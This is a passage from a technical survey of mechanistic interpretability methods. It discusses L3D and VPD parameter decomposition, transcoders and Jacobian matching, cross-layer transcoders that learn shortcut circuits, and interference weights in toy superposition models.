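In the toy model of superposition, every weight belongs to exactly one circuit. The pentagon's matrix has ten weights, two for each feature's column, so a method that recovers the columns never has to divide a weight between features. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) object that this makes the test too easy, because the network's features are in superposition but its circuits are not. They think real networks are very unlikely to have this structure, since circuits that share no weights would soon use up the available ones.

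### Circuits that share weights

L3D decomposes gradients instead of weights. It runs the network on one input and measures the distance $D$ between the output and a reference, the network's output on another randomly chosen input. It then computes the gradient of $D$ with respect to the weights. If the network does not use a circuit on this input, small changes to the circuit's weights should barely change the output, so the gradient should have almost no component in those directions.

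L3D tries to rebuild each gradient from a few directions in a learned list:

$$\nabla_W D \approx V^{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V^{\text{in}}\,\nabla_W D$$

The matrix $V^{\text{in}}$ turns the gradient into one score per direction, $\Lambda$ keeps the largest tenth of the scores in a batch and sets the rest to zero, and $V^{\text{out}}$ turns the resulting scores back into a gradient. Training reduces the difference between this reconstructed gradient and the original. Each column of $V^{\text{out}}$ is a low-rank direction in weight space, which Chrisman and colleagues call a subnetwork.

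On a network with five features in two dimensions, L3D found five subnetworks almost exactly parallel to the features' directions. The reconstruction error was 19 percent, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features that are active together.

Chrisman and colleagues then trained a network of the same design, with ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs, to output $Ax$ instead of $x$, where $A$ is a 10 × 10 matrix of random numbers between 0 and 3. Every output mixes all ten inputs, so the weights from the hidden units to any one output serve ten circuits. L3D again found one rank-one subnetwork per input, with an error of 6.4 percent. When they multiplied the reading and writing weights inside each subnetwork, the products matched the entries of $A$ with an $r^2$ of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect linear fit). The network itself may account for some of the mismatch,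 because the product of its two weight matrices has rank at most five, while a random $A$ almost always has rank ten. As with compressed computation, the circuits used as ground truth come from the task, not from the trained weights.

L3D can produce this answer because its subnetworks do not have to add up to the weights. Parameter decomposition has the same problem with the second matrix as with the output matrix of the compressed computation network, because there are too few hidden units for one full-strength piece per input. None of the tests of APD and SPD described so far used the $Ax$ network. Adding L3D's subnetworks together would not rebuild the network, but they do indicate which weights to change to affect one computation. Moving the pentagon network's weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the matching output, and a large enough move switched it off.

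Two harder tests gave less clear results. In one, 30 inputs formed six groups of five that were always on or off together, so each circuit should have had rank five. Given eight rank-three subnetworks, L3D used six, one per group. But rank-one subnetworks rebuilt the gradients almost as well as rank-five ones, so the test doesn't show that L3D can determine a circuit's rank. Rank one was nearly enough partly because a group's five inputs, when on, are random numbers between 0 and 1. They form a vector that points mostly the same way each time, and a single direction captures 80 percent of its mean squared size.

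The other network computed the squares of five inputs using four hidden layers. L3D found one subnetwork per square, but the error rose to 32 percent. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of this error to keeping only a tenth of the scores. With five subnetworks, that allows an average of half a subnetwork per input.

### Circuits that merge into one piece

Methods whose pieces do add up to the weights can fail in another way. Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a hand-built network that runs exactly one circuit on each input. The neurons of each layer form blocks, and the input includes the addresses of two blocks, say 3 and 5. The data start in block 3. In the next layer, the address of block 5 puts a large negative bias on all the other blocks, so the ReLU sets them to zero and only block 5 holds data. The data then return to block 3 in the same way and keep alternating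 between the two blocks. Each pair of addresses selects its own weights, so eight blocks are enough for 64 circuits.

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues use this construction to show a weakness in the importance penalty. They calculate that 64 rank-one circuits fit into layers of 21 neurons, in groups of eight that share the same origin or target neurons. Suppose two circuits write to the same neurons, along $u$, but read from different ones, along $v_1$ and $v_2$. Their weights add up to

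$$u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u\,(v_1 + v_2)^\top,$$

which is again a rank-one matrix. When only the first circuit is running, the activations along $v_2$ are zero, so the merged piece writes exactly what the first circuit's own piece would have written. Circuits that read from the same neurons and write to different ones can merge too, because the extra output lands on silenced blocks.

Merging circuits does not increase SPD's losses, because the merged pieces still sum to the weights and reproduce the output, and each input still requires one piece. A decomposition could therefore return eight pieces for the 64 circuits and score perfectly on every measure that SPD optimises.

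Two mechanisms can also merge into one piece in the toy model of superposition. The pentagon avoids this because no two of its columns lie on the same line, but Elhage and colleagues also found networks that store features in opposite pairs. If one column is $w$ and the other is $-w$, the two merge into $w\,(e_1 - e_2)^\top$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the unit vectors for the two inputs. The importance penalty favours this merger because an input with both features on then needs one piece instead of two.

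The activation along the merged piece's reading direction is positive when feature 1 is on and negative when feature 2 is on. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this pattern in some of their language-model decompositions. Certain subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated roles, depending on whether the incoming activations pointed strongly along the reading direction or against it. They argue what would happen in the ping-pong network but don't report running a decomposition on it. Gibson tested the construction only in one-layer networks with randomly chosen circuits, and it does not directly extend to several circuits running at once. Nothing yet suggests that training would produce such a network.

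### A penalty on frequent use

VPD discourages merging with a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of inputs on which the network needs a piece. Let $s_c$ be the sum of piece $c$'s importances over a batch, each raised to the power $p$. If every importance is 0 or 1, $s_c$ simply counts inputs. Apart from a division by the batch size, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{frequency-minimality}} = \sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c).$$

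For a batch that uses each circuit in a group of eight once, the costs are:

| | One merged piece | Eight separate pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that need each piece | 8 | 1 |
| Importance penalty | 8 | 8 |
| Frequency penalty | 8 log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 | 8 × log₂ 2 = 8 |
| Importance penalty plus half the frequency penalty | 20.7 | 12 |

The last row uses the relative weights from the main VPD run. As batches get larger, the reduction in frequency penalty from separating the eight circuits approaches 3 per input, so the incentive to separate them doesn't fade. The frequency penalty also doesn't reward cutting a piece into two parallel halves, for the same reason that SPD's importance penalty doesn't.

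Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by counting bits. A rounding error in a stored piece does harm on every input that uses the piece. To keep the total harm below a fixed limit, pieces that are used more often must be stored more precisely, and the number of bits required grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. But they arrived at the formula largely by trial and are not confident that it is the best choice. In their experience, giving the logarithm too little weight tends to produce fewer pieces, each with more unrelated roles.

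The penalty may also split things that belong together. For example, a neuron might fire for any of eight animals, where each animal has its own input direction and only one appears at a time. The neuron's input weights have the form $u\,(v_1 + \dots + v_8)^\top$, like eight merged circuits, so the frequency penalty again favours eight pieces. Yet many people would call "any animal" a single mechanism. A good test network for this penalty would contain both cases, with a known answer for each.

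### Pieces that cancel

Two pieces can also cancel each other on some input, like the 5 and −5 in the earlier split of a weight of 2. The strict rule then counts both as needed, because neither can be removed alone.

This matters when we combine explanations of different inputs. If the explanation of the first input leaves out both A and B, and the explanation of a second input includes A alone, then a network built from both explanations contains A without B and gets the first input wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues want to explain a whole network by combining explanations of single inputs, which only works if adding the pieces that an input's explanation left out doesn't make the network get that input wrong.

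Random masks easily detect one large cancelling pair, but many small cancelling effects are harder to detect. If A and B change the output by 1 in opposite directions, independent random masks leave an average error of a third. Suppose instead that a decomposition has 1,000 supposedly unneeded pieces, half of which add 0.01 to the output and half of which subtract 0.01. Keeping all the positive pieces and removing all the negative ones gives an error of 5. Random masks typically give an error of about 0.09, and the chance that they give an error of even 1 is below one in $10^{25}$.

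VPD therefore searches for harmful masks. It keeps SPD's mask formula, but an optimiser chooses the numbers $r$ that SPD draws at random. The optimiser computes how the output error changes with each $r$, moves all of them in the direction that increases the error, and clamps them between 0 and 1. During training, VPD keeps the values of $r$ from one batch to the next and updates them three times per batch, which takes much less compute than restarting the search for each batch. It still uses random masks as well, mainly because training can otherwise stall early. For evaluation, it restarts the search on each batch and takes more steps.

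Bushnaq and colleagues compared two decompositions of the same language model that differed only in whether training included the search. The one trained with the search reproduced the model's predictions better, especially when small values of $r$ almost removed the unneeded pieces. This is evidence that training on random masks alone leaves flaws that the search reduces. It doesn't show that those flaws were cancelling pieces like A and B, which remain theoretical.

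### Why not demand complete robustness?

The 1,000 small effects could equally come from a correct decomposition. When a network computes in superposition, the circuits that an input does not use still add a little noise to the output. The noise has no consistent sign, so most of it cancels. An unrestricted search could keep every circuit whose noise is positive and remove the rest, which would again produce an error of 5. The strict rule would then count all 1,000 circuits as needed on an input that uses none of them.

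Bushnaq and colleagues accept that such circuits are slightly involved in the output, but still want to leave them out of the description. This makes the description far shorter and keeps it accurate for almost any removal someone might want to make. For example, an engineer might remove the pieces a model needs only for biology. The edit should not affect other subjects, and it is very unlikely to match the pattern of noise in an unrelated sentence. If it did, it would spoil the model's output on that sentence and few others.

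In evaluation, VPD has to use the same values of $r$ for every input in a batch, because masks that exploit the noise in one input do little to the others, while a systematic flaw causes errors on many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. Their language-model decomposition withstands a search of 20 steps moderately well but fails badly after 160. They suspect that a better decomposition could do much better, but it is hard to say how much of the failure is a flaw without knowing how much noise the model's real circuits produce. On a toy network with known circuits, a tester could calculate the worst error that harmless noise can cause and compare it with the error the search finds.

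### Have the fixes passed the old tests?

The VPD paper reports results only for language models. Bushnaq and colleagues say they used toy models to get the adversarial loss working and to develop their advice on settings, but they give no recovery scores for those models. They write that random masks alone are enough for many toy models, and that the problems appeared when they moved to larger models.

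The toy model of superposition did not reveal this problem, partly because of its design. When feature 1 is on, the column of an absent feature can only scale that feature's own output, so small errors from many columns cannot add up. In the pentagon with columns of length 1 and biases of −0.309, no choice of masks for the other four columns changes any output. SPD's decomposition would therefore pass even an unrestricted search over masks on inputs with one active feature. The columns also cannot merge, so a perfect score on the pentagon does not show whether VPD's two additions work.

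SPD's importance function sloped slightly below zero, which allowed negative masks. Bushnaq and colleagues found that preventing them largely removes the spurious splitting that SPD showed when the importance penalty was too strong. This probably includes the splitting of the compressed computation network's output matrix. If so, some of that matrix's splitting came from a technical fault in SPD rather than from the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy.

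An undated note on the website of Goodfire, where several of VPD's developers work, provides some indirect evidence. In the note, *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner took 20 existing decompositions of toy networks, 15 made with SPD and five with VPD, and grouped their subcomponents by how often they were active together. Mayner scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when they match the known mechanisms perfectly and about 0 when they match only by chance. The VPD decompositions, all of two-layer networks, scored 0.970. That score covers only their input matrices, because Mayner excluded all ten output matrices after they failed a preliminary check on how their pieces aligned with the outputs. Nothing was excluded from the 15 SPD decompositions. The note also expands VPD as "variational" parameter decomposition, so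 these five runs may not have used the adversarial method.

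## Do transcoders learn the mechanism of the layer they replace?

Transcoders do not always learn the mechanism of the layer they replace, even when they predict its outputs almost perfectly. Unlike parameter decomposition, a transcoder does not have to account for the original weights. In tests on toy networks with known mechanisms, one transcoder memorised a data point that the original layer processes like any other, and another turned a two-step computation into a single step.

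### A wide stand-in for a layer

Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and layers of neurons called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, built transcoders for the MLPs, an idea that others had proposed but not explored in detail. Each transcoder is a single wide layer of ReLU units:

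$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input and $z$ lists the activations of the transcoder's units. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction along which one unit reads, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction along which it writes. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z(x)\rVert_1.$$

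The first term is the squared difference between the two outputs. The second adds up the activations, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours sparsity. Neither term contains the MLP's weights.

The motive was to follow features through an MLP. Researchers had used sparse autoencoders to find features before and after it, but one such feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The effect of an earlier feature on a later one therefore depends on the rest of the input. An experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, without showing whether English surnames would activate it too. With a transcoder in each layer, the direct effect of unit $i$ on a later unit $j$ is

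$$z_i(x)\,(w_i \cdot r_j),$$

where $w_i$ is the direction along which unit $i$ writes and $r_j$ the direction along which unit $j$ reads. Only the first factor depends on the input, so researchers can study the second once for all inputs. Using such products, and without reading any of the text, Dunefsky and colleagues worked out that one unit for the language model GPT-2 small fires on semicolons between citations.

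But $w_i \cdot r_j$ describes the transcoders, and it describes the language model only if the transcoders compute their outputs in the same way as the MLPs. Dunefsky and colleagues tested a transcoder by putting it in place of an MLP and measuring how much worse the model then predicted text. Transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, but this test checks only a transcoder's outputs, not how it computes them.

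Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, thinks researchers, himself included, underestimated this change. A sparse autoencoder describes activations, so if it picks awkward directions, its description is harder to use but still true. A transcoder amounts to a claim about how the layer computes its output from its input, and that claim can be false even if the transcoder gets every output in the training data right. It may then fail on other data.

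A transcoder's mechanism can differ only so much from that of the layer it replaces, because it has to match the layer's output after one nonlinear step. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. If two of them had to hold the same memory contents after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. He then built a small example in which this constraint is not enough to make the transcoder learn the layer's mechanism. He asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting, and to have low confidence in all of them.

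### Memorising a point the layer does not know

The layer in Olah's test computes absolute values, with two neurons for each coordinate:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i) = |x_i|$$

Each $x_i$ is usually zero and otherwise a random value between −1 and 1. Every function has its own neurons, so the layer does not compute in superposition, and a correct transcoder has one unit per neuron. Transcoders learned this solution easily, though Olah had to change the sparsity penalty. When the penalty was a plain sum of activations, transcoders used their spare units for duplicates. Olah replaced it with a penalty that uses tanh, which levels off, so that the penalty depends more on how many units are active than on how active they are.

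Olah then made one data point recur. The point $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$ took up a fixed share of the training data, 5 percent in the light case. The layer has no special treatment for $p$. It fires three neurons, one for each coordinate that is not zero. The transcoder, however, acquired a unit of the form

$$y \mathrel{+}= p\,\text{ReLU}(s\,p\cdot x - b),$$

which recognises $p$ and writes $p$ to the output. The units for the first three coordinates also changed direction, so that they stayed silent on $p$.

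The sparsity penalty explains why, since only one unit now fires on $p$ instead of three. The new unit also adds almost nothing to the penalty on other inputs. With slope $s = 1$ and $b = 2$, it outputs exactly $p$ on $p$ and fires only when the first three coordinates add up to more than 2, which requires all three to be active. If each coordinate were active on 5 percent of ordinary inputs, the unit would fire on about one in 380,000 of them.

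Keeping the other three units silent on $p$ makes them respond wrongly to some other inputs. For example, a unit that reads $x_1 - (x_2 + x_3)/2$ is silent on $p$ and still gives the right answer when only $x_1$ is positive. But it also fires when $x_2$ alone is negative, and the transcoder must either leave the resulting error or correct it elsewhere. Memorising lowers the total loss only if it reduces the sparsity penalty by more than these wrong responses add to the loss. That reduction is proportional to the share of repeats times the strength of the sparsity penalty. This fits Olah's finding, from varying both, that neither repetition nor a sparsity penalty is enough alone and that the amount of memorisation depended on their product.

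He measured memorisation by looking at what each unit writes when the input is $p$. Let $y_f(p)$ be that contribution for unit $f$, $\hat p$ the vector $p$ scaled to length 1, and $e_j$ the unit vector for coordinate $j$. Then

$$m(f, p) = \text{ReLU}\Big(y_f(p)\cdot \hat p \;-\; \max_{j \le 3}\, y_f(p)\cdot e_j\Big),$$

and the transcoder's total is the sum over all units. The measure is positive when a unit's output matches the whole of $p$ better than it matches any single coordinate:

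| Output on $p$ (first three coordinates) | Match with $\hat p$ | Best match with one coordinate | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), a correct unit | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0), two coordinates merged | 1.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| (1, 1, 1), the memorising unit | 1.73 | 1 | 0.73 |

Olah calls this a crude measure. It also requires knowing which point recurs and how the layer handles it. Language models very likely memorise some of their data, so a transcoder should have a unit for the memorised text. We could not tell such a unit from a false one by looking at the transcoder alone.

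### Matching the slopes as well as the outputs

The memorising unit gives the right output for $p$ but responds wrongly to small changes in it. If we lower $x_1$ slightly, the layer lowers only $y_1$, while the memorising unit lowers $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ together. The Jacobian is the matrix of these responses: its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For the first three coordinates at $p$, with $s = 1$, the two Jacobians are

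$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the transcoder's loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$$

In the example the penalty equals 6, one for each wrong entry. Changing the memorising unit's slope cannot remove it, because a single unit has a Jacobian of rank one and the layer's Jacobian has rank three, so the penalty is always at least 2. Reaching that minimum requires $s = 1/3$ and $b = 0$. With those values the unit fires on about half of all ordinary inputs that involve any of the three coordinates, so it no longer singles out $p$.

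The Jacobian is also connected to mechanisms more generally, because each active neuron in a ReLU layer contributes a rank-one matrix to it, made from that neuron's input and output weights. We cannot compare two layers' weights directly, because reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not the computation. Neither change affects the Jacobian. Across many inputs, the Jacobian also reflects which neurons are active together.

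Computing whole Jacobians during training would be far too slow, since a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million entries for every data point. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and compares the results, which takes little computing:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\; K\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\rVert_2^2$$

With a suitable constant $K$, the average over random vectors equals the full penalty. If each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 at random, $K = 1$. In the example, the two vectors whose three entries have the same sign give 12 and the other six give 4, so the average is $(2 \times 12 + 6 \times 4)/8 = 6$. A single draw gives an inaccurate estimate, but the errors average out over training.

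When Olah added this penalty, the memorising unit disappeared. The units for the first three coordinates stayed slightly rotated, so the transcoder did not fully return to the right answer.

A transcoder can also contain units that contribute large slopes while incurring little penalty on activation size. Olah observed such units, which have large weights and very negative biases and are barely active. The tanh penalty reduces the incentive to learn them. Matching the Jacobian exactly is also a problem in networks with superposition. If a feature uses ten neurons that also help to represent other things, then activating it should give the Jacobian one large singular value for the feature and nine small ones for everything else those neurons do. The nine are interference, and a transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would have to reproduce them. Olah therefore wants a better but imperfect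 match, and how much mismatch is harmless remains an open question. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still lists Jacobian matching as a proposed solution.

Measurements on language models suggest that ordinary transcoders match the slopes poorly. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. Transcoder units that closely copy a single MLP neuron account for nearly all of this similarity. Those units alone also reach about 0.3, while the remaining units reach only about 0.05. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second transcoder from a different random start, most of the units that appeared in both transcoders were also copies of neurons.

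Interference should keep any sparse replacement below a perfect score, so a score of 0.3 alone does not show that the transcoder has the wrong mechanism. But in late layers, the MLP's own most active neurons matched the Jacobian at least as well as the whole transcoder did. The transcoder units that do not copy neurons may still be useful, because many respond to particular pairs of words that no neuron responds to specifically. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure, though, whether the model itself represents such features.

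### Units that write to several layers

In a language model, the same feature often appears in several successive layers, each of which strengthens it. If every layer has its own transcoder, each one needs its own unit for the feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this duplication with a cross-layer transcoder, whose units read from one layer and write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the input at layer $\ell$, the unit activations and the predicted MLP output are

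$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU works like a ReLU but outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus the sparsity penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\rVert\,a_i^\ell\big),$$

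where $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is a single long vector that joins together everything unit $i$ writes to all the layers, and $c$ is a constant.

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter circuits than separate transcoders do. In the comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from the input words to the prediction had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen units, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to units in layer 1.

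The cross-layer transcoder may have removed more than duplicates. In the separate transcoders, Copenhagen units also activated a Denmark unit, and the two groups then strengthened each other. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the cross-layer version shows none of this, so it would be unfaithful if the language model really works this way.

They hoped that varied training data, and the requirement to match every layer's output, would limit such problems, but they offer no guarantee and rely on experiments to check. In one experiment, they corrected the replacement model to match the original model's outputs exactly on a chosen prompt, then disturbed both models at the same point. The two models responded differently. One layer later, the effects of the disturbance had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

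### Two steps turned into one

A network with a known two-step mechanism can show directly whether a cross-layer transcoder skips a step. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of such a network by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

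$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0, and if they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. All nine values have their own coordinates, so superposition plays no part.

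Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 units per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, none of its second-layer units fired. Its first-layer units wrote the final answer $i$ directly, along with $e$ to $h$. Eight first-layer units remained in use, and about two were active on an average input. Four of the eight each fired for one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and set all the outputs to match. The other four fired when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values.

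Separate transcoders for the two layers also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but they kept the second step. The second-layer units took only $e$ to $h$ as input and fired only when the answer was true.

An ablation shows that the cross-layer transcoder gets the mechanism wrong. If we stop $e$ to $h$ from reaching the second layer of the original network, $i$ is always 0. The transcoder computes $i$ directly from $a$ to $d$, so if its mechanism were right, the ablation would make no difference.

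Lange and colleagues propose the same kind of ablation for deciding when a cross-layer unit is legitimate. If several layers only add to the same feature, breaking the link between them should not destroy it, and one unit can fairly represent their combined contribution. If a later layer instead turns one feature into another, breaking the link destroys the new feature, and the circuit should show two steps.

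### Why training prefers the shortcut

Once a unit is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the sparsity penalty. The penalty depends on the length of the joined vector, so if a unit writes to nine layers with equal strength, that length is 3 times what it would be for one layer, not 9 times. The tanh reduces the difference further. If the penalty for writing to one layer is tanh(1) = 0.76, the penalty for writing to all nine is tanh(3) = 0.995, while nine separate units would have a total penalty of 6.9. In versions that limit only the number of active units, writing to additional layers adds no penalty. Lange and colleagues argue that training therefore moves computation into early units wherever a single step can imitate several.

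In the Boolean network, the true circuit is not even the sparsest solution. Each XOR is true on half the inputs, so on average one first-layer neuron is active, and the second-layer neuron is active on a quarter of the inputs. That makes 1.25 active units. A table with one unit for each of the 12 inputs on which any neuron fires needs only 0.75. (These counts are for the raw outputs. Lange and colleagues standardised theirs, so a silent neuron no longer had the value zero and the transcoder needed more active units.)

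With 32 units per layer and 16 possible inputs, such a table fits easily. Each input also makes up 6.25 percent of the data, a larger share than the repeated point in the light version of Olah's test. Separate transcoders had the same data, but a table would not have made the second layer's transcoder any sparser, because a unit that copies neuron $i$ is already as sparse as possible. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may not be feasible with many more inputs, which could force a transcoder to keep the intermediate steps.

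### Is a circuit wrong if its outputs are right?

When Lange and colleagues posted the experiment online, one reader asked them to try inputs other than 1 and −1 and see whether the transcoder still agreed with the network. The reader thought faithfulness was about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Lange liked the test but thought faithfulness required more than matching outputs. For example, one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, and both will give the same answer for every pair of numbers. The reader cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and did not want to argue about definitions.

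Another reader thought a one-layer transcoder could be faithful for this task. Lange replied that it could not, because the real circuit has two steps. A one-layer transcoder can reproduce the outputs perfectly, but its purpose is to show how the network computes them.

The Boolean network itself illustrates the disagreement. We can replace the second step with four units that read the inputs directly:

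$$\begin{aligned} i' ={}& \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3) \\ &+ \text{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3) \end{aligned}$$

This formula agrees with $i$ on the 16 training inputs and on every other combination of values between −1 and 1, but it can fail outside that range. For $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the network outputs 1 and the formula gives 0. A transcoder that had learned this formula would pass the reader's test on all intermediate values and still miss the second step. The trained transcoder may not have learned this formula, and Lange and colleagues do not report trying other inputs.

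The formula is enough for predicting outputs between −1 and 1, but not for changing the network, because removing $e$ alters the network's answer and leaves the formula's unchanged. This is a practical reason to ask for more than correct outputs, even on familiar inputs.

### Signs of the shortcut in language models

If the argument about the loss is right, cross-layer transcoders of language models should rely too much on early layers. Lange and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, where the first layer often had more than three times as many active units as later ones. When they jointly trained separate transcoders in an otherwise matching set-up, every layer had a similar number of active units.

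The pattern is less simple in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. They allowed 360 active units per token (a word or part of a word), and training determined how these were divided among the layers. Most of the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, received 12 to 14 units each. But layer 3 also received 13.8, although it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9, with units from earlier layers helping to reconstruct its output. Zhuo and colleagues connect the extra units in the first layers to the argument by Lange and colleagues. The bias towards early units therefore seems to be present, but here it does not outweigh the difficulty of the middle layers.

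The cause is less certain. Lange and colleagues suggested penalising what a unit writes to each layer separately, so that writing to nine layers would incur nine times the penalty of writing to one. A reader who tried something similar on a Qwen 3 model reported little change in how the active units were spread over the layers. The experiment was informal, but it suggests that the joined vector may not be the main cause.

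Shabalin and Piotrowski studied two cross-layer transcoders that others had trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a transcoder unit wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron of the model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this as a preliminary sign that the connections across layers do not reflect the model's own computation. However, a unit that correctly combined the computations of neurons in several layers might also resemble none of them closely, so the correlation could appear even if the connections did reflect the model's computation.

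Cross-layer transcoders do sometimes recover interesting structure from a known mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied them to one that researchers had already studied in GPT-2, which makes the model predict an end year for a war that is later than its start year. They recovered some of its structure, though there were hints that different sparse replacements divide the mechanism differently.

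Lange and colleagues found the sharpest disagreement between separate transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder on the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B can recite. They examined how the model predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The separate transcoders showed a general circuit for present-tense verbs working together with units that favour forms of "sell". The verb units fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead, and had much the same effect in an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb units, and its circuit looked like pure recall from the first two layers.

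One reader thought this showed only that the transcoder had missed a feature in one case. Lange answered that the sparsity penalty encourages missing intermediate features, and that more case studies were under way. The two transcoders also came from different developers, so differences in training may have contributed. The suppression experiment is good evidence that the verb direction affects the model's predictions, but it doesn't establish that the model computes "present-tense verb" as a separate step when it recites the licence. Lange and colleagues accept that the model may be using a lookup table here. If so, the cross-layer transcoder would be accurate, and the intermediate step would be an artifact of the separate transcoders.

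## Can methods that seek sparse connections tell real connections from interference?

A transcoder keeps few of its units active on any one input, but it doesn't limit how many connections each unit has. In a network with superposition, even a correct and very simple mechanism can have many connections. The pentagon network copies each of five features to its own output, and the effective weight from feature $j$ to output $i$ is $(W^\top W)_{ij}$. All 25 of these weights are nonzero, although only the five on the diagonal copy features. The mechanism for feature 1 is a single column of $W$, but it connects feature 1 to every output.

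A sparse-connectivity method should ideally keep the five useful connections and discard the other twenty. Keeping the largest weights does not reliably do this. The table gives the change in the network's squared error, averaged over inputs, when we set a single entry to zero. We assume columns of length 1, biases of −0.309 and features that are each active 5 percent of the time, and we ignore the rare inputs with three or more active features.

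| Entries of $W^\top W$ | Number | Value | Change in error when we remove one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 5 | 1 | +0.012 |
| Features 72° apart | 10 | 0.309 | +0.0001 |
| Features 144° apart | 10 | −0.809 | −0.0004 |

The −0.809 entries are nearly as large as the useful ones, but the network improves when we remove one. The 0.309 entries help slightly because, when features 1 and 2 are both on, each raises the other's output, offsetting some of what the bias subtracts. Without the bias, these entries would not be useful. If training could set all 25 entries and the biases freely, the best network would be the identity matrix with no biases.

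### What counts as interference?

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) discusses two definitions of interference, which classify the 0.309 entries differently. Under the first, interference is the difference between an effective weight and the ideal weight the network would have if its connections did not have to pass through a narrow layer. The 0.309 entries are all interference by this definition. Under the second, a weight is a real connection if removing it raises the loss, and the same entries meet this standard, though only barely.

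Olah and colleagues trained a network with the same design as the pentagon, but with 100 features in 20 dimensions. It has 10,000 effective weights, 100 of which do the task. They trained a second network from a different random start and compared the two weight by weight. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They stopped training early because this made the results look more like those from a language model. With full training, the real weights agreed perfectly and the interference weights still differed, although they became more structured.

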